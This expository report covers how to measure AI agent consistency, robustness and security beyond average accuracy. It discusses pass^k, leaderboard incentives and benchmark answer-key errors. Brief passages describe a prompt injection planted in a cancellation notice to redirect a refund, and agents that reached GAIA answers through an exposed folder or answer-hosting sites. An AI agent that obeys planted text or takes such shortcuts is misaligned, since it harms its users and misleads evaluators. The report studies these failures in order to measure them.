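# Measuring Consistency, Robustness and Security in Machine Learning Beyond Average Accuracy

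## What average accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Average accuracy is the share of test cases that a machine learning system gets right. Developers, researchers and buyers commonly compare systems by this number. It leaves out three properties that matter to anyone relying on the output. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at the same case, under the same conditions, give the same result. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the wording of a request or the format of some data changes without anyone intending harm. Security is how well the system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail or leak information. Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ widely on all three.

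### Tasks, runs, benchmarks and agents

A task is one test item, such as a question to answer or a customer request to resolve. A run is one attempt by a system at one task, from a fresh start. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls a task a "test item" and a run a "trial". A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading each run. A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores.

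An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a web browser, and acting on the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers use it for systems that only call tools, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time. These three kinds of system need different tests.

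*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on airline customer service. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A separate language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions that allow only one correct outcome under the policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent's replies contain the required facts. The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, so an agent that announces a booking it never made scores 0.

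The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on the 50 airline tasks of this benchmark, all run in the same scaffold. Each model gets one accuracy figure and one cost. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 54.0% at a cost of $180.49, and DeepSeek R1 scored 10.0% at $30.18. Newer models have since replaced these. The scores were also flawed from the start. A later check found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, as cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026).

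### An average over tasks and runs

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, and write pₜ for the probability that the system solves task t in a single run. This is the per-task success rate. Average accuracy is the mean of these rates:

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

An evaluator can't observe pₜ directly but can estimate it as c/n by running the task n times and counting c successes. Yao and colleagues use the mean of c/n over all tasks as their main score. If n is 1, every ratio is either 0 or 1, but their mean is still an unbiased estimate of A, so one run per task is enough to produce a leaderboard score. However, a single run leaves the individual rates almost entirely unknown, because one success is compatible with any rate above zero.

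*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. Both are averages, so the limits described below apply to both.

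### One refund request under four conditions

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent, "Can I get a refund for order 12345?" and the airline's policy allows the refund. Rabanser and colleagues use a request like this to illustrate inconsistency, with an agent that approves it in three out of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. If the true success rate is 0.6, the chance that two customers in the same position who send the same message get the same decision is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

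Now the customer writes "I'd like my money back for booking 12345." The meaning is the same, so the correct result is too. A robust agent approves this version about as often as the original. Changes can also happen where the customer doesn't see them. After a software update, the flight database might return its fields in a different order, or write a date as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". Changes like these, which should not affect the correct result, are called perturbations.

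Finally, suppose the agent must read a cancellation notice from an outside travel site before deciding, and an attacker has added a line telling the agent to pay the refund to a different card. This is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material the agent reads and meant to make it serve the attacker instead of its user. The customer's message is the same as at the start, but the attacker chose the added text and can try other wording if this fails.

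### What each property averages or maximises

Let s(t, e) be the probability that the agent solves task t in one run under conditions e, which cover the wording, the data formats and everything else around the task. The benchmark fixes one set of conditions, e₀, so pₜ = s(t, e₀). Let h(t, a) be the probability that attack a succeeds when an attacker makes it during task t.

| Property | What varies | What the evaluator computes |
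|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Tasks and runs, under e₀ | Mean of pₜ over tasks |
| Consistency | Runs of one task, under e₀ | Spread of results, for instance pₜ(1 − pₜ), then the mean over tasks |
| Robustness | Conditions e, drawn from a set of ordinary perturbations | Mean of s(t, e) over tasks and perturbations, compared with A |
| Security | Attacks a that fit the attacker's budget | Maximum of h(t, a) over those attacks, then the mean over tasks |

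Consistency is the closest of the three to accuracy, but two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. A steady agent always solves the same six and fails the other four, while an erratic agent solves each of the ten with probability 0.6. Both have an average accuracy of 60%. The airline could find the four tasks that the steady agent fails and send those to its staff, but it could not do this with the erratic agent, which may fail any of the ten.

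An evaluator who runs each task only once cannot tell these agents apart. The result of a run is 1 with probability pₜ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pₜ(1 − pₜ). That is zero on every task for the steady agent and 0.24 on every task for the erratic one. When the results of all ten tasks are pooled, the variance is A(1 − A), which is 0.24 for both agents. This total is the sum of the average variance within tasks and the variance of pₜ between tasks. All of it lies between tasks for the steady agent and within tasks for the erratic one. With one run per task, the evaluator sees only the total, which depends only on A.

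NIST found the same split in real results. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other with judgements on whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their performance varied more across the table questions than across the logic questions.

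Accuracy does limit inconsistency, because the average variance within tasks can never exceed A(1 − A), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy, 0.0099 at 99% and zero at 100%. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They agree that this is true of a system with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent benchmarks. But even a perfect score guarantees consistency only on the benchmark's tasks under e₀. Because s(t, e) could be lower under other conditions, an agent that approves every refund request in the benchmark's wording could still fail when customers use their own.

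The formal definition of robustness as an average comes from work on image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) averages accuracy, the probability that a classifier labels an image correctly, over 15 kinds of damage to the image, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. It also defines a variant that checks only whether the label stays the same after a small change, regardless of whether the original label was correct. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund under every wording of the request would score perfectly on the variant but zero on the measure that counts correct results.

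Security is measured by the worst case rather than the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich define this as the lowest accuracy that anyone can cause by adding a change smaller than a budget b to the image. Their formula applies the same change to all images. An attacker who tailors the change to each image can do at least as much damage, and is usually the one to plan for. For an agent, the budget covers what the attacker knows, what text they can plant and how many attempts they can make, all of which a threat model has to specify. A separate h is needed because the attacker's goal may not be to make the task fail. For example, the agent might refund the customer correctly and, in the same run, send the customer's records to a stranger.

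An agent can have a high average success rate and still fail every time on a particular input. Suppose there are 100 possible versions of the cancellation notice, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time with 99 of them but never with the remaining one. The average success rate is 89.1%, and the minimum is zero. A tester who picks 20 versions at random will miss the harmful one in four cases out of five. An attacker who finds it once can use it every time.

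Tests on image classifiers have shown that a model can be robust without being secure. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial images, which attackers had already learned to bypass, still provided substantial robustness to common perturbations. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a neural network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. These are old results on a different type of system, but the reason behind them is general. A mean over many cases gives little weight to a rare bad one, while a maximum depends entirely on the worst case.

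The line between consistency and robustness is less sharp because it depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. Repeated runs of an airline task in τ-bench keep the customer's instructions and the database the same, but the simulated customer phrases the messages differently each time, so some of the variation in results comes from changes in wording. An evaluator who replayed identical messages would be measuring something slightly different, which would also be called consistency.

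### The comparison with safety-critical engineering

Industries in which failures can kill people have long had separate requirements for repeatable behaviour, graceful degradation and bounded harm. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed standards in aviation, nuclear power, cars, rail and other fields, and found that these requirements recur under different names.

Repeatable behaviour corresponds to consistency. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires flight-critical programs to behave deterministically, and the nuclear standard IEEE 603 requires safety systems to act reproducibly within tight time limits. Graceful degradation, which means that performance declines gradually as conditions get worse, corresponds to robustness. Aircraft equipment is tested at extreme temperatures and under vibration and lightning. For cars, the standard ISO/PAS 21448 deals with failures that occur even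 though every component works as designed, such as when a sensor reaches its limits. Bounded harm concerns the consequences of failure. Aviation certification grades failures from minor to catastrophic and aims to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that the comparison has limits. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system and a bounded range of operating conditions. AI agents currently have none of these. Customers can type anything to the refund agent, and its tools and data change over time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their measures as a working substitute until the formal groundwork exists, and a good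 score on them falls far short of aircraft certification.

Their scheme also omits security, as it covers natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the agency is now revising, lists "secure and resilient" as a separate characteristic from "valid and reliable" and "safe".

### Calibration and severity of failure

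Two properties outside this report's main subject affect how much consistency, robustness and security matter. One is calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the refund agent reports 80% confidence in a group of decisions, about 80% of them should be correct. The airline can then set a confidence threshold below which a person takes over. But calibration alone does not make such a threshold useful. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every request and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which decisions need checking.

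Severity is the amount of harm a failure causes. A benchmark that grades each run as 0 or 1 gives a 0 both to a wrongly refused refund, which the customer can appeal, and to a payment to a stranger's card, which the airline may never recover. Some harmful conduct can also score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can breach the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass the database check.

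Rabanser and colleagues describe a case against Air Canada that involved both properties. A customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for travel to a funeral. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount as a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. The airline's actual policy did not allow refunds after travel. The chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty, and the customer bought a full-fare ticket relying on its answer. When the airline refused to pay, the customer went to a tribunal in British Columbia, which held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages.

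## Why leaderboards rank systems by average accuracy

Most leaderboards leave out consistency, robustness and security for practical reasons. A ranking needs one number per system, and average accuracy is the easiest to get. Repeated runs and perturbed inputs multiply the amount of testing, and a published list of test cases cannot include an attacker who adapts to each system. Once a ranking exists, developers also focus on what it measures.

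### Reducing several properties to one number

Ranking systems on several properties requires deciding how much each one counts. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard that accompanies the study by Rabanser and colleagues, shows how this choice affects the ranking of 15 agents. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks third on overall reliability, behind an agent with 74.6% accuracy. An agent with only 50.3% accuracy ranks first on robustness. The overall reliability scores match a plain average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, so a user who cares mainly about one of these would want a different ranking.

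Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used economics to describe the gap between what a leaderboard rewards and what people need. They treat the leaderboard and the practitioner who uses a model as two consumers, and compare the benefit, or "utility", that each gets from the model. A practitioner benefits from accuracy, speed, small size, robustness and fairness, and improving one of these without changing the others never makes the model less useful. The leaderboard's utility depends only on the model's rank.

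When a leaderboard ranks models by average accuracy, a gain in accuracy earns credit only if it moves the model up a place. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple models score 78% and 81% and the best large model scores 92%. A small model with 85% would suit many users, but its developer would get no credit. Leaderboards also ignore the cost of running a model, so the top-ranked one can be too expensive to use. And a model that withstands hostile or unfamiliar inputs ranks no higher than a fragile one with the same score.

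Leaderboards aren't the only incentive developers have. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that developers build cheaper models even when leaderboards don't reward them, because users want them. Since no single ranking can suit everyone, they propose that leaderboards require developers to report more statistics and let each user choose how to weight them. But most of the statistics they name, such as model size, energy use and response time, are easy to record during an ordinary test, while measuring consistency and robustness requires additional runs.

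### The cost of additional runs

Even one run per task can be expensive, because an agent may call its language model hundreds of times to complete a task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, estimated that one pass through SWE-bench, a set of more than 2,000 programming tasks, could cost over $8,000 if spending were limited to $4 per task. They suggest that this expense is why papers on agents rarely give error bars. When they ran published agents five times each, many of the original papers' accuracies were higher than the best of the five new results.

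*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) also reports that high prices forced its team to rely on single runs for most evaluations. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected that evaluation to cost about $20,000.

Many tests cost less than that. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one agent on a selection of HAL's benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version of SWE-bench, at several hundred dollars. But running every task five times under the original conditions and five times under each of three perturbations takes 20 runs per task, which would raise the $800 to $16,000 for each agent.

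Repeated runs also take time, and the system may change before they finish. HAL's team found that the hosting company Together AI had switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the service's name. An evaluator who ran half the repeats before the switch and half after would have mistaken the difference between two models for inconsistency in a single model.

### Why a fixed test set cannot measure security

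Security depends on the worst case, so the highest success rate on a benchmark's finite list of attacks is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If the list is public, developers can also train their systems to resist those attacks. The airline's refund agent might learn to ignore one planted sentence telling it to pay a different card but still obey the same instruction when it is reworded.

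HELM, a large evaluation of language models, left out deliberate attacks because approximating the worst case was not feasible. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes many queries to each model, with each query adapted to earlier results.

If a leaderboard hired people to attack each system separately, its ranking would be harder to interpret. Each system would face different attacks, so a low attack success rate could mean either that the system was secure or that its attackers were unskilled.

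### Tuning to the ranked score

Kapoor and colleagues examined the top agent on the leaderboard for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The agent, STeP, had an accuracy of 35.8%, more than ten percentage points above the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This would stop working if the site changed the structure of its addresses, but WebArena does not test such changes. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the procedures made sense for STeP's research goal, but they object that the score could mislead a company choosing an agent for real websites.

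Benchmarks usually guard against overfitting with a held-out test set, which developers cannot see while they build the system. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, seven had no such set and no stated plan to add one. A benchmark meant to measure general skill in a domain, such as web browsing, needs hidden tasks of new kinds, not just hidden examples of familiar ones. Only one of the eight benchmarks with this aim had such tasks or planned to add them.

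Developers also tune to scores other than accuracy. LMArena, for example, ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. In April 2025 it announced that Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to change its own policies and add the public version (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers would probably tune in the same way to a leaderboard that ranked systems on a fixed set of perturbations.

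Agents can also find shortcuts their developers never intended. The Princeton team found that its scaffold for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches, had left the correct answers in a folder the agent could read. In many other cases, the agent went directly to a website with a copy of the answers. The team has since removed the answers from the folder and blocked common sites that host them.

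### HELM and its simplification

HELM was the main early attempt to score many properties at once. Liang and colleagues tested 30 language models on 16 core scenarios, which are uses of a model such as answering questions about a story or classifying film reviews. They measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency where possible, covering 98 of the 112 pairs of scenario and property. HELM raised the share of core scenarios for which the average model had published results from 17.9% to 96.0%. The whole evaluation, including 26 more specialised scenarios, cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours.

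To measure robustness, HELM altered each test question in several harmless ways, such as adding typos, and counted the model's worst result. This is stricter than averaging over the alterations, but it doesn't measure security because nobody searched for alterations to defeat a particular model. Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across models, with some large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the questions were altered.

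HELM takes its seven properties from a long list of those that AI researchers study. It includes only properties that an outsider can measure by sending text to a model and reading its reply. It excludes security and reliability because, according to the paper, measuring them requires knowledge of the broader system around the model.

A year later, the same team's *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) called the original "quite heavyweight" and cut it down to a much smaller test of capabilities. The original had repeated its tests with three random selections of the worked examples in each prompt, while HELM Lite used one. It dropped calibration because the probabilities needed to calculate it were no longer available for many newer models, and it dropped perturbations because the robustness scores had closely followed accuracy. That second reason is a good one if the aim is to rank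 models, since another measure that gives nearly the same order adds little, but it is less reassuring to someone about to use a model like TNLG v2.

HELM Lite combined results from different scenarios using the mean win rate, which is how often a model scores better than another model, averaged over scenarios. This avoids adding up scores with different units, but a model's win rate can change when other models join the comparison, even if its answers stay the same. A later leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), compares models by their mean score. HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers now maintain the software, and the existing results remain public.

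### Adding cost and logs to agent leaderboards

Kapoor and colleagues argued that agent evaluations should report cost along with accuracy. They compared published agents with simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One simple method asks the model again, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever its program fails the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best published agent's, and one elaborate agent, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as the simple method. They concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, because anyone can raise it by paying for more attempts.

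For each benchmark, HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the systems that offer the best accuracy for their price. The most expensive system was among these on only one of the nine benchmarks. HAL also compared models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher setting did not improve accuracy.

HAL also used a language model to check the logs of runs for particular kinds of behaviour. In the airline tasks, this check found agents that charged the wrong credit card and one that refunded $200 when the instructions allowed $100. It also revealed that the scaffold used in these runs, taken from τ-bench's official repository, included test-set tasks among its worked examples. The team had already spent about $1,000 on the runs and had to exclude them from the accuracy results.

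These changes help a buyer see how an agent reached its score and how much that cost. They do not show whether the agent would get the same score again, because most results still come from single runs under one set of conditions.

### The case for averages

Average accuracy is simple to measure and compare, because it needs only one run per task and every system can attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. It is also statistically stable, because chance errors on individual tasks largely cancel out. If a system solves 60% of 500 tasks with one run each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 2.2 percentage points. If the true success rate on a single task is 60%, an estimate from five runs has a standard error of about 22 points. A worst-case measure can be even less stable, since one newly discovered attack may raise the attack success rate from near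 zero to near 100%.

Because so many benchmarks report a comparable score, researchers can also combine them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that places AI models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using AI models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the old model's benchmarks have become too easy to be useful.

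These advantages matter more to some readers of a score than to others. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know whether a new training method improves a model, from developers choosing a system for a product. An average on a fixed test suits the researchers but can mislead the developers. In NovelQA, for example, a model receives all the questions about a novel at once, while real users would ask them one at a time. A system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book when the questions come together, but less than a twentieth as much when they come separately.

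### Wrong answer keys and rare failures

Ranking systems by average accuracy can also work despite some mistakes in the answer key, because the better of two systems still comes out ahead if the mistakes affect both equally. A claim that a system rarely fails is much more sensitive to these mistakes. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs, and 2% of tasks have a key that marks correct runs as failures. The benchmark will record failures in about 3% of runs, and the agent will have been right in about two thirds of those. Repeating the tasks won't correct this, because the key is wrong every time. The faulty tasks will also make the agent look more consistent than it is, since every run of them gets the same grade.

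In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions were widespread enough in benchmarks to hide real failures. They revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove these errors. Leading models of the time still made mistakes on the revised questions, including primary-school maths word problems. Without the revisions, researchers could easily have blamed the last few failures on the benchmarks.

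τ-bench is a much more serious case, with faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. If all 24 had been impossible to pass, no agent could have scored above 52%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54.0% in HAL, so at least one of the faulty tasks could be passed. But when nearly half the tasks have errors, the benchmark cannot show whether an agent fails one customer in ten or one in a hundred.

Finding such errors takes careful work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual reviews of the airline tasks with reviews by two language models. For each failed run, the models received the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They were told to skip successful runs, so they could not have found answer keys that accept wrong results.

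The second kind of error also occurs in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *Veritas* (2026) identified 24 airline tasks whose reference solutions make no change to the database, so the grader cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing, and passes both. Newer benchmarks also start out with many mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer service agents with emotional users, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction before release.

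### What current leaderboards publish

Princeton's tracker comes closest to covering consistency, robustness and security. It reports 12 measures from repeated runs and from three kinds of perturbation: reworded instructions, changes to data formats and faults in the agent's tools. It doesn't measure resistance to attacks, since its "safety" scores cover only rule violations and the harm they cause. It also uses only two benchmarks, and the newest models it covers, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

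The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Inconsistency, perturbations or attacks can affect that number only if at least one of the benchmarks scores them. On the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch tests most models several times, including 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and publishes the mean with a range of one standard error on either side. The range shows how precisely Epoch knows the average, not how often the model changes its answer to a particular question.

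Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also publishes a widely used index. The current version combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one run per task for two tests of office work and five for a test on long documents. The methodology's table of tests has columns for repeats, scoring and weight, but none for perturbations or attacks. One of the office tests does account for severity by giving an agent no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule.

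Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents averages three tests and gives agents three attempts at every task. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies the score for one of these tests, Terminal-Bench, as pass@1, which is another name for average accuracy. That score doesn't distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one with the same average. The company could distinguish them without any more runs by reporting how often the three attempts agree.

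## Measuring whether repeated runs agree

To measure an agent's consistency, evaluators have to run each task several times and summarise the results. Some credit an agent for succeeding at least once and others only for succeeding every time, so they can rank the same agents differently from the same runs.

### Repeating a task

The procedure has four steps:

1. Reset the environment to its starting state, including databases, files and anything the tools have stored.
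2. Run the task from a fresh start and grade the result as 1 or 0.
3. Repeat both steps until there are n runs, count the successes c, and use c/n as the estimate of the per-task success rate.
4. Calculate the chosen measure for each task, then average it over tasks.

Resetting the environment between runs is easy to overlook. If one run refunds order 12345 and the refund stays in the database, the next run faces a different task, because the correct response is now to refuse a second refund. Li, Ko and colleagues point out in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) that sharing database rows or stored tool data between runs makes repeated-run scores unreliable. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox, restores the starting state and opens a separate set of tools for every run.

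The model, scaffold and grader also have to stay the same throughout, because a per-task success rate belongs to one particular combination of them.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two common measures extend average accuracy to several runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averages over tasks. If the runs are independent and the success rate on a task is p, then

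pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, and their averages over tasks equal average accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless p is 0 or 1.

pass@k became popular in research on code generation, where a program can run tests on each attempt and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench because customer service has no such filter. An airline can't let its agent handle a refund eight times and keep the best attempt. It needs the agent to be right each time a customer makes the request.

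Yao and colleagues use c and n to give unbiased estimates of both measures, meaning estimates that are right on average over many repeated evaluations:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second formula gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of these groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40.

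Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, which overestimates the chance that three runs all succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that cubing the rate is equivalent to drawing three of the observed runs with replacement. The same success can therefore count two or three times, although reusing a run provides no new evidence.

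The shortcut is biased because it cubes an estimate of the success rate, and errors in the estimate don't cancel out after cubing. If the true rate is 0.8, the correct answer is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If many evaluators each do five runs at that rate, some will see five successes and others three or fewer. Their unbiased estimates will average 0.51, but their cubed rates will average 0.58. The two averages are equal only when k is 1 or when the true rate is 0 or 1.

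The unbiased formula needs at least k runs per task, and it gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes, even if the agent could sometimes succeed k times in a row.

### Two agents with 60% accuracy

The two agents from the first section show how much these measures can differ. The steady agent solves the same 60% of tasks on every run, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any given run.

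| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Extra attempts don't change the steady agent's results, so its pass@5 and pass^5 both stay at 0.60. The erratic agent fails all five attempts at a task with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, so its pass@5 is about 0.99. It succeeds on all five with probability 0.6⁵, so its pass^5 is about 0.08. It would therefore rank far above the steady agent on a leaderboard that used pass@5 and far below it on one that used pass^5.

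The table also shows why an evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the average accuracy to the fifth power gives 0.08 for both agents, which is far too low for the steady one. In general, pass^k lies between Aᵏ and A, where A is average accuracy. It equals Aᵏ when every task has the same success rate, and A when the agent solves each task either every time or never.

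Real agents fall between these limits. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had an average accuracy of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

### Outcome consistency

pass^k combines two things, because an agent can score badly either by being inconsistent or by being consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore define a separate measure of whether the runs agree, regardless of which result is correct. Their outcome consistency for a task is

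(2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ = c/n

and they average this over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a single run, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is the same as (2p − 1)². It also equals twice the probability that two runs agree, minus 1. Two runs of the erratic agent agree 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses, so its outcome consistency is 0.04.

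Outcome consistency is only informative alongside average accuracy, because an agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect score. The metric is meant to separate consistency from capability, but this can make an improved agent look worse. If a developer improves an agent so that it solves half the runs of a task it used to fail every time, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.

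The formula also reads too high when there are few runs. Its expected value is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n

so the excess is 4p(1 − p)/n. At p = 0.5 the true outcome consistency is 0, but with five runs the expected score is 0.2. Five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes they all agree by luck. The erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04. An agent that always or never solves each task gets no such bonus, so the bias makes erratic agents look closer to steady ones than they are. With 20 runs it is a quarter as large.

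One way to remove the bias is to count the pairs of runs that agree. Three successes and two failures form ten pairs, of which four agree. Doubling that share, 0.4, and subtracting 1 gives −0.2. The score for a single task can be negative, but the average over many evaluations is correct.

Published scores may also use different formulas, so it helps to check which one was used before comparing them. Rabanser and colleagues thank several readers for spotting a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation. Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, a web page on how the same group calculates its metrics, gives a formula that divides the variance by p̂(1 − p̂) instead of 0.25. With five runs, this formula gives 0 to any task with both successes and failures, and 1 to any task where all runs agree. A task with one failure therefore scores the same as a task with two, and the average over tasks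 is the share of tasks where all runs agree.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

ThinkingBox applies these measures to more recent agents. Its 507 tasks come from five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. An agent might have to change a booking, add a driver to an insurance policy or give an employee access to software. As in τ-bench, the agent has a written policy and tools, it talks to a simulated user who reveals some facts only when asked, and a program checks the final state of the database.

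A run fails if the database ends up with a wrong value, a missing record or an unwanted change, but the agent can take any steps to reach the right state. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply, for instance to make sure it doesn't disclose confidential information.

Grading the final state catches failures that are hard to see in a conversation. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had ended the conversation normally after calling at least one tool that changes data. A grader that checked only for a finished conversation and an attempted change would have passed all of these runs.

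Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, or 10,140 runs per model. The table shows six of them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
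| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.5% on single runs to 47.5% when all 20 runs must succeed (pass^20), and Kimi-K3 falls from 57.4% to 17.6%. Both pass^20 scores are still far higher than they would be if each model had the same chance of success on every task. With a 66.5% chance on every task, Claude Opus 5 would have a pass^20 of 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%.

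The real figure is more than a thousand times higher because success rates differ widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks in all 20 runs and 106 in none. It solved the other 160 about 60% of the time on average. Requiring 20 successes in a row removes most of those 160 tasks from the score but keeps the 241.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real examples of the steady and erratic agents. Their average accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. A company that can check each result and try again might prefer Kimi-K3, which solved nearly every task at least once, but one that needs the same request to succeed every time would do much better with GPT-6 Astra.

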